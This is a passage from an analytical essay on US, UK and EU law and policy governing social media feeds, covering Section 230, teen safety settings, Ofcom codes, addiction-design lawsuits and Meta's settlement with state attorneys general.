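3. The first protection in Section 230 covers only information that someone else provided.
4. If the feed is the company's own expression, someone else did not provide it.
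5. A company that owns its judgments therefore risks losing Section 230, while one that disowns them risks losing the First Amendment.
6. Owning them also invites accusations of bias, so a company has two reasons to present its feed as a reflection of what users do.

The Federalist Society's *Let the Algorithm Speak* calls the two protections "inversely related". The computer scientists Liu, Hadfield-Menell and Lipton had already complained in *When Curation Becomes Creation* (2021) that platforms chose what people saw yet had almost no liability for it.

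Step 4 is the weak step because it treats a selection and the things selected as the same speech. A newspaper's letters page is the newspaper's work, but each letter is still its writer's. Kagan made the same distinction when she wrote that individual messages may come from others while "the larger offering is the platform's". Truth on the Market's *Between a TikTok and a Hard Place* (2024) objects that the phrase "first-party speech" does not appear in *Moody*, and that Section 230's definition of a protected service includes curating. That definition covers providers of tools that "pick, choose" and "organize" content, so Congress evidently expected some protected services to select what people see.

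The history of the statute supports this objection. In 1995 Prodigy faced much the same dilemma as TikTok, and Congress passed Section 230 to remove it. If exercising judgment made a feed the company's own speech for every purpose, a company that deleted hate speech could be sued over whatever remained, which is the rule Congress rejected. The law professor Eric Goldman made this criticism bluntly in the title of a post, *Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit*.

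The court's defenders can reply that removing abuse from a message board is different from picking one video out of millions and sending it to a ten-year-old. A claim about that choice doesn't depend on treating TikTok as the video's author. McBrien (2024), in *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning*, thinks the court reached the right result for the wrong reason, because the claims concerned TikTok's own design and could have proceeded without *Moody*. If he is right, a company can be liable for a dangerous recommendation whether or not it calls the feed its own speech, so disowning its judgments would not protect it.

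A platform that loses Section 230 immunity can still win its case. In July 2025 a New York appeals court dismissed claims that social media had radicalized the man who murdered ten people at a Buffalo supermarket. The court rejected *Anderson* and added that a platform would win even if *Anderson* were right, because the First Amendment would protect the platform's own speech. The judges called this a "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose" proposition in the companies' favor.

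But a company may also lose under both Section 230 and the First Amendment. On August 5, 2026, a federal judge in California refused to block a state law on feeds for minors while Meta and TikTok challenge it. *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, argues that less protection under Section 230 should bring more under the First Amendment, but warns that this ruling puts the trade-off in doubt. Five days after the ruling, the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 is a defense against liability, not an immunity from suit. Techdirt objects that Section 230's main value was to end weak cases early. A company with only a defense usually cannot appeal until a final judgment, which may mean paying for a trial.

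The dilemma is therefore real for recommendations in some courts, but it barely applies to demotion. *Anderson* concerned a video that TikTok promoted. When a company demotes a post and its author sues, *Moody* and (c)(2) both favor the company, more clearly so if it says it found the post objectionable. Facebook also began looking for neutral-sounding methods long before 2024, at a time when courts routinely applied Section 230 to feeds. The law might explain why a company would rather not say it recommends a post because it is good, but it does not explain why Facebook avoided saying it demoted posts because they were bad.

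### Pressure without a law

Politicians can pressure platforms over their content judgments even when courts protect those judgments. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (June 2024), two states and five social media users argued that Biden administration officials had pressed platforms to suppress posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue because they had not shown that the officials, rather than the platforms' own judgment, caused particular restrictions. Platforms had begun restricting such posts before many of their contacts with officials took place. The Court did not decide when persuasion becomes coercion. But a month earlier, in a case about the National Rifle Association, it had held unanimously that officials may not coerce companies into punishing speech the officials dislike.

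Zuckerberg complained about this kind of pressure in his August 2024 letter to Jim Jordan. After Trump returned to office, federal officials began pressing in the opposite direction. In February 2025 the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into "tech censorship" and asked people whom platforms had banned, shadowbanned or demonetized to describe their experiences. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, called such censorship "potentially illegal". The request for comments closed that May and did not itself create any duty.

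The Federal Trade Commission cannot order a private company to be neutral, but it can sue over deceptive statements and over agreements between competitors. Its power over deceptive statements gives companies a reason to be open about their standards, since a company that promises neutrality and then demotes one side is easier to accuse of deception than one that publishes what it demotes. The commission used its power over agreements in June 2025, when, as a condition of a merger between the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic, it barred the combined company from agreements to steer clients' money away from publishers because of their politics. That weakens one source of pressure on platforms to reduce offensive content.

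Companies also paid to end lawsuits they had a good chance of winning. Trump had sued Facebook, Twitter and YouTube over his 2021 suspensions. A judge dismissed the Twitter case in 2022 because the First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies. In 2025, Meta settled for $25 million, X for about $10 million and YouTube for $24.5 million, or nearly $60 million in all. Sums that large are hard to explain as a way to avoid litigation costs. The companies had suspended Trump openly and under their own rules, so the settlements showed that openly moderating content can be risky, as Facebook's staff had learned from the Trending affair in 2016.

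American officials have objected to European rules too. In August 2025 Ferguson warned more than a dozen technology companies that censoring Americans to satisfy foreign governments could violate American law. After the European Commission fined X that December, the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the country, including Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who championed the Digital Services Act. A global platform may therefore face a European fine for limiting too little content and an American investigation for limiting too much. Separate feeds for each region would reduce the conflict, and Meta already checks facts differently inside and outside the United States.

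### Proposals to change Section 230

Members of both parties want to change Section 230, but for different reasons. Democrats mostly complain that companies leave up too much, and Republicans that they take down too much. The main proposals would affect judgments about content in different ways:

- Representatives Anna Eshoo and Tom Malinowski proposed to treat a service that uses an algorithm to rank or recommend posts as a creator of them. This would put step 4 of the dilemma into the statute.
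- A draft from Sen. Warner's office would make (c)(1) a defense that the company has to prove, and would remove it for speech the company was paid to carry. It keeps the protection for restricting objectionable material.
- Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham introduced a bill in December 2025 to repeal the whole section two years after passage, which would give Congress time to write a replacement.

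By August 2026 Congress had passed none of these bills, and courts had done more than legislators to narrow the law. In November, senators hoped to attach online safety measures to the annual defense policy bill (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*).

Outright repeal of Section 230 would reopen the question decided in the 1995 Prodigy case, whether a company that moderates its users' posts is liable for them as a publisher. If courts ruled the same way again, a company would be safest knowing nothing about its users' posts and expressing no view of them. Large platforms could not stop moderating without losing advertisers, so they would probably delete more posts that might bring a lawsuit. They would then have a legal reason, as well as a political one, to moderate the remaining posts with rules that ignore what a post says.

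## Teenagers, sensitive content and rules about design

Lawmakers, like companies, are drawn to rules that don't depend on a post's content, especially where teenagers are concerned. A video that glamorizes extreme dieting can harm a fifteen-year-old and still be legal. A legislature that bans it may violate free speech law, and a company that condemns it has to distinguish it from ordinary dieting advice. Lawmakers and companies have therefore turned to settings, time limits and feed design, although neither group has avoided judging content entirely.

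### Instagram's list and its switch

In 2020, Instagram published guidelines on what it tries not to recommend. The lawful posts they list include discussions of self-harm, suicide and eating disorders, sexually suggestive pictures, and promotions for vaping, weight-loss supplements or cosmetic procedures.

In July 2021 Instagram added the Sensitive Content Control, which at first covered only Explore, a page of posts from accounts the user does not follow. Users could choose "Allow", "Limit" (the default) or "Limit Even More", but people under 18 could not choose "Allow". Instagram extended the control to its other recommendations in 2022.

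The control lets users influence how much sensitive content they see, but Instagram decides what counts as sensitive. A single setting also covered very different kinds of content, so someone who wanted more burlesque had to accept more fighting and vaping. Since few people change settings, most adults saw what the default allowed.

Meta gradually took away teenagers' choice of setting. Under the rules in *New Protections to Give Teens More Age-Appropriate Experiences on Our Apps* (2024), Meta moved every teenager to the strictest setting and hid posts about self-harm and eating disorders from their main feeds, even if a friend had written them. Meta's example was a person describing a continuing struggle with thoughts of self-harm, which the company called an important story but thought unsuitable for some young readers.

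In September 2024 Meta introduced Teen Accounts, which it promoted to parents as a source of peace of mind, according to CBS News' *Meta launches Instagram for teens to address social media concerns*. Instagram automatically gave these accounts to users under 18. They combined the strictest content setting with rules unrelated to content, such as private profiles, muted notifications at night and a reminder to leave the app after an hour. Users under 16 needed a parent's permission to loosen these settings.

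### Borrowing the film rating

On October 14, 2025, Meta announced that Teen Accounts would be "guided by" PG-13, the American film rating that warns parents that some material may be unsuitable for children under 13. Instagram would stop recommending posts with strong language, risky stunts or marijuana paraphernalia to teenagers, and would block their searches for words such as "gore".

The rating gave Meta a standard that parents already trusted and that Meta had not written. But the Motion Picture Association (MPA), the trade group behind the ratings, had not agreed to judge anything on Instagram. It sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter on October 28. Ortutay (2025) reported in *Meta hit with cease-and-desist letter over use of ‘PG-13 ratings’* that the group called the comparison misleading and feared it would erode trust in film ratings. In December Meta changed the phrase to "inspired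 by movie ratings for ages 13+", according to a timeline from the Motion Picture Association (2026).

Meta and the Motion Picture Association (MPA) settled on March 31, 2026. MPA chairman Charles Rivkin said in *Meta Agrees to MPA's Limits on "PG-13" References for Instagram Teen Accounts* (2026) that the two systems "operate in very different contexts". Meta reworded its announcement, *Instagram Teen Accounts Will Be Inspired by 13+ Movie Ratings Criteria* (2025), to state that the MPA does not rate or endorse anything on Instagram. A Meta spokesperson said in TheWrap's *Meta and MPA Reach Compromise to Limit PG-13 Rating References* that the company's policies for teenagers did not change. The dispute therefore concerned only how Meta described judgments it had made itself all along.

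A film rating also fits a feed badly. Raters can watch a whole film, but a feed has no end and differs for every viewer. A single video about losing weight might pass any PG-13 test, but a teenager could watch sixty of them in an evening. Campaign Asia's *Meta rolls out global 13+ content restrictions for teens* reports that Meta later made the 13+ settings the default for teenagers worldwide and limited how much they see in one session about topics such as nutrition, weightlifting and anxiety. Meta still has to choose the topics under that rule, though it does not have to call any single post bad.

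### Do teenagers see less of it?

Outside tests have mostly found that sensitive content still gets through the protections. In 2025, Accountable Tech and Design It For Us, a youth advocacy group, ran five Teen Accounts for two weeks. Instagram recommended sensitive content to all five, and posts about poor body image or disordered eating to four.

For *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises*, a September 2025 report, former Facebook engineering director Arturo Béjar worked with academic researchers and child-safety groups to test 47 of Instagram's safety tools. They found that 8 worked as advertised, 9 worked with limitations, and 30 were ineffective or no longer existed. Meta called the report misleading. The report's count gives a rarely used tool the same weight as the main content filter, so it is a better measure of whether Meta kept its promises than of what teenagers see.

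The Molly Rose Foundation is a British charity set up by the family of Molly Russell, who died at 14 after viewing self-harm material. Between November 2024 and March 2025, it ran accounts in the name of a 15-year-old girl that had engaged with posts about suicide, self-harm and depression. It judged 97 percent of the videos that Instagram then recommended in Reels to be harmful. Most teenagers do not behave like these accounts, so the figure is a poor guide to the average feed, but those who do are the ones the filter most needs to protect.

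During the 2023–24 school year, Meta surveyed 1,149 teenagers and examined what Instagram had shown them, in an internal study that Jeff Horwitz reported in October 2025. Of the posts shown to the 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, 10.5 percent were close to eating-disorder content, compared with 3.3 percent for the others. The study could not establish whether the posts caused the feelings or the feelings led to the posts. Meta's existing screening tools, which it had built to find posts that broke its rules, had missed 98.5 percent of the sensitive content the researchers identified.

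The study predates Teen Accounts, and none of the outside tests compared similar teenagers with and without the new limits. Meta could make that comparison by giving the limits to a random group of teenagers first. It ran a similar experiment with reshares in 2020.

### Britain's two answers

British lawmakers faced the same problem as Meta and chose different solutions for adults and children. The Online Safety Bill that the government introduced in March 2022 would have required the largest platforms to explain in their terms of service how they treated certain lawful content harmful to adults, such as abuse or the promotion of self-harm, but would not have required them to delete it.

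Critics argued that companies would delete lawful posts anyway once a statute called them harmful. Kemi Badenoch, then running to lead the Conservative Party, said the government should not be "legislating for hurt feelings". In November 2022 the minister responsible, Michelle Donelan, dropped these duties. Under the Act that passed in October 2023, platforms must remove illegal content and apply their own terms consistently, and the largest must let adults filter what they see. The Act still has to specify what the filters cover, which includes content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders and content that abuses people for characteristics such as race or religion. Parliament had moved from requiring companies to state a position on such content to requiring a setting to filter it, much like Instagram's.

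For children, the Act states the judgment outright. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, turned its categories into codes of practice that treat recommendations as follows.

| Category for children | Examples | What Ofcom's codes ask of feeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Primary priority content | Pornography, and posts that encourage suicide, self-harm or eating disorders | Keep it out |
| Priority content | Bullying, hatred, serious violence, dangerous stunts, harmful substances | Give it much less prominence |
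| Other content that risks significant harm to many children | Kinds that a service identifies in its own risk assessment | Give it less prominence |

The duties took effect on July 25, 2025. The measures on feeds apply to services with a medium or high risk of showing such content, and a service may use other methods if it can explain how they meet the duties. Companies must act on posts that are likely to fall into a category, without waiting for a moderator to confirm it. Meta had stopped most demotions based on this kind of prediction in the United States six months earlier.

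Because of the list, a company doesn't have to argue about whether promoting anorexia is bad for children, but it still has to decide which posts promote it. A girl who posts about her recovery and includes her lowest weight may help some readers and give others a weight to aim for.

### What Ofcom has found

Ofcom's early enforcement concentrated on suicide forums and pornography sites, and the ten most popular pornography sites in Britain now check ages. In March 2026 it asked Facebook, Instagram, Roblox, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube to make several changes, including safer feeds. According to Ofcom's *tech firms’ responses to our call for action to protect children* (2026), Meta promised to extend the 13+ settings from Instagram to Facebook in Britain, while TikTok and YouTube offered no significant change and said their feeds were already safe for children.

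Ofcom's surveys suggest otherwise. In November and December 2025, 73 percent of 11- to 17-year-olds recalled seeing harmful content in the previous four weeks, about the same as in the spring before the duties began. Of those, 53 percent had seen it on TikTok, 36 percent on YouTube, 34 percent on Instagram and 31 percent on Facebook (Ofcom, 2026). These shares do not show which feeds are most dangerous, because popular services will come up more often.

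The 73 percent figure is also a crude measure of progress, because a child who saw forty harmful posts in April and four in November would answer yes both times. When Ofcom asked about one particular instance, 35 percent of the children said they had been scrolling their feed, more than named any other route. If that share held for all exposure, a perfect filter on feeds would still miss nearly two-thirds of it. Analyzing Ofcom's data, the Lisbon Council notes that exposure through comments rose from 14 to 21 percent, while exposure through deliberate searches fell to 1 percent. Companies seem to have cleaned up search, where blocking a few words is very effective.

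Ofcom stressed that its May report did not decide whether any service had broken the law. It demanded details of how Meta, TikTok and YouTube protect children and considered inspecting their systems directly. In October it published its statutory *Report on content harmful to children* (2026). Nation.Cymru's headline on the law's first year was *Online safety laws has so far not helped protect children in UK* (2026).

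The government had already announced restrictions on social media for under-16s on June 15, 2026, as Ofcom (2026) noted when it updated its March demands. An age limit does not require anyone to classify posts, but it also keeps children from harmless ones.

### Why American plaintiffs blame the scroll

Section 230 usually blocks claims over what other users posted. So when American families sue over a child's depression or eating disorder, their lawyers blame features the companies built rather than the posts the child saw. They point to infinite scroll, which loads new posts without end; autoplay, which starts the next video automatically; and notifications that draw users back.

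*Lemmon v. Snap*, a 2021 appeals court ruling, gave them a model. The parents of two of the young men who died in a car crash at more than 100 miles an hour blamed a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed on a photo. The court let the case go ahead because the parents would have had the same complaint even if nobody had posted anything.

Feeds are harder to separate from posts, and two California judges treated design claims differently in 2023. Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees the state cases, let negligence claims proceed because the plaintiffs alleged that the features caused harm regardless of what the posts contained. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal cases, considered each feature separately. She held that Section 230 barred design claims over endless feeds, but not over poor age checks, weak parental controls or accounts that were hard to delete.

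The first state trial ended on March 25, 2026. According to Reuters' *Meta, Google lose US case over social media harm to kids* (2026), a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had negligently designed platforms that harm young people, and awarded a 20-year-old woman $4.2 million from Meta and $1.8 million from Google. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million a day earlier. That jury found that Meta had misled consumers about safety, a claim that depends on the company's promises and does not require proof of defective design.

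The Los Angeles award was small, but the case was a test for thousands of others. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Risk Big Tobacco-Like Fallout After Addiction Trial* (2026) said the verdict could weaken the companies' legal protection. In June a judge refused to overturn it, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Both companies appealed in July.

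Jury selection began on October 28 in a second test trial, over endless scrolling and Snapchat's "Snapstreaks", which count the consecutive days two friends have exchanged messages. Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial* and *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* report that both defendants settled before the trial went further. Nobody will know whether the design theory holds until the appeals court rules on the first case.

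### Meta's settlement with the states

Meta's settlement with state attorneys general in August 2026 changed far more than the verdicts did. The main agreement is worth up to $17.1 billion, and a separate one with Texas brings the total to about $18 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). About 30 percent of the main sum depends on TikTok and YouTube adopting matching restrictions and making payments of their own, EPIC explains. Without that condition, a limit on Instagram might send teenagers to another app.

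ABC News' *Meta settlement sparks social media changes for teens* (2026) describes the main terms, most of which should last ten years:

- Teenagers get two hours a day on Instagram and Facebook combined, unless a parent allows more. Direct messages do not count.
- Most of both apps close to them from midnight to 6 a.m., and notifications are silent during school hours.
- They can choose a feed without personalized recommendations and turn off autoplay. A parent can require either.
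- The apps hide the number of likes by default and block filters that imitate cosmetic surgery.

Only the ban on filters is based on a judgment about what teenagers see. Security Affairs' *Meta to Pay Up to $18B Over Teen Social Media Use* objects that Meta does not have to remove posts that make users feel worse about their bodies, and can still maximize engagement within the two hours.

The option to use a feed without recommendations was due in December 2026. *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that this feed shows posts from followed accounts in chronological order, and that teenagers who choose it can still open the recommended feed. The time limit and the night block apply by default, so they should affect many more teenagers than this option does.

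### State feed laws and the European cases

New York's SAFE for Kids Act (2024) bars platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. It defines this as a feed that chooses or ranks users' posts using information about the user or the user's device, and the definition doesn't mention addiction. A personalized feed that showed a girl only algebra lessons would therefore count as addictive, but a chronological feed of the 500 dieting accounts she follows would not.

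California passed a similar law the same year. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit let most of it stand for the time being, because whether a personalized feed is a company's own expression depends on how the feed works. But it blocked a rule requiring companies to hide like counts from minors by default, reasoning that the state was restricting particular information. Eleven months later, Meta agreed to hide like counts in its settlement with the attorneys general, although the court had not let California require this by law.

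European regulators can go further because the Digital Services Act requires large platforms to reduce risks to minors and to users' well-being. In 2024 the European Commission challenged TikTok Lite, an app that gave people points for watching videos, and TikTok agreed to withdraw the rewards program from the EU. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's main app was addictive by design, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalized recommendations, and that its screen-time reminders were too easy to dismiss. The Commission suggested turning off infinite scroll over time and adding effective breaks, including at night, but did not propose requiring TikTok to remove any videos.

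### Can a feed be defective whatever it shows?

Taken literally, the answer is no, because an endless feed of railway timetables would keep almost nobody awake. The invented figures below, for the minutes an average teenager spends watching after midnight, show why that does not settle the question.

| What the feed contains | Feed that stops after 20 posts | Endless feed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Railway timetables | 0 | 0 |
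| Cooking videos | 15 | 40 |
| Dieting videos | 15 | 40 |

The design of an endless feed matters only if the content interests teenagers. When it does, they sleep 25 minutes less because of the feed, and a jury can find that out without asking what the videos were about. Regulators similarly control how slot machines work, even though the machines would be harmless if they paid out nothing.

The answer also depends on the injury. If a plaintiff complains of lost sleep, cooking and dieting videos do the same damage. If she developed an eating disorder, they do different damage, and her complaint about scrolling is partly a complaint about dieting videos. The lawsuits often allege both kinds of harm.

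Personalized ranking is the hardest feature to defend as pure design, because its purpose is to choose posts. Turning off autoplay doesn't change what comes next, but turning off personalization replaces one selection of posts with another. The new selection can be worse. In 2020, for example, a chronological feed showed Facebook users a larger share of political content.

### Do design rules restrict content anyway?

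Techdirt, which has opposed many of the laws in this field, argues that plaintiffs have relabeled editorial decisions about users' posts as "product design defects". In *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), it says this guts Section 230 without a repeal, and that experts reject the addiction science behind the verdicts. A small forum could not afford even one such trial. The fear is that a company facing thousands of lawsuits will look for posts that would upset a jury and hide them, even if the legal claims are about scrolling.

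Time limits restrict speech as well. The same limit that stops one teenager from watching stunt videos stops a gay classmate in a hostile town from reaching a support group. A rule that applies only to minors also requires a company to find out who is a minor, which can mean age checks for adults who would rather stay anonymous.

Defenders of design rules can answer that American courts have long accepted some limits on the time and manner of speech if the limits apply regardless of its message and leave other ways to communicate. A midnight closing time applies to every opinion alike, and teenagers can still send messages. Rules about design also give officials less power over ideas than a list of harmful topics would. The case for a closing time doesn't depend on whether heavy use is a medical addiction, since a teenager who watches until 3 a.m. loses sleep either way.

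That answer works well for closing times, autoplay and notifications. It works less well for large damages over "addictive" feeds, because a company knows exactly how to comply with a closing time, but after a verdict of negligent design it has to guess which feature, or which posts, the next jury will blame.

### Ranking by long-term value

*Better Feeds*, published by the Knight-Georgetown Institute in March 2025, proposes an alternative to simply banning personalized ranking. Its expert group included Ravi Iyer and Jonathan Stray, who had also helped write the 2024 paper on signals other than engagement. It argues that laws requiring chronological feeds are the wrong remedy because such feeds reward accounts that post constantly. It recommends that platforms instead rank for "long-term user value", meaning outcomes that match what people want on reflection, and make such a feed the default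 for minors.

To check this, platforms would keep a random group of users on an unchanged feed for a year or more and publish how they fared compared with other users. Independent auditors would verify the results. The second industry workshop estimated that a two-week test would miss most of a ranking change's effect. Platforms would also publish the data and weights that their feeds use.

This plan requires someone to choose a measure of value rather than list bad posts. A company could choose retention, which would count against clickbait but do little about sensitive posts if Cunningham is right that demoting them rarely improves retention. A measure based on teenagers' sleep or mood would be closer to what parents worry about, though ranking experiments have seldom had a detectable effect on well-being. *Better Feeds* would let companies choose their own measures, even daily visits,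 as long as they disclose them.
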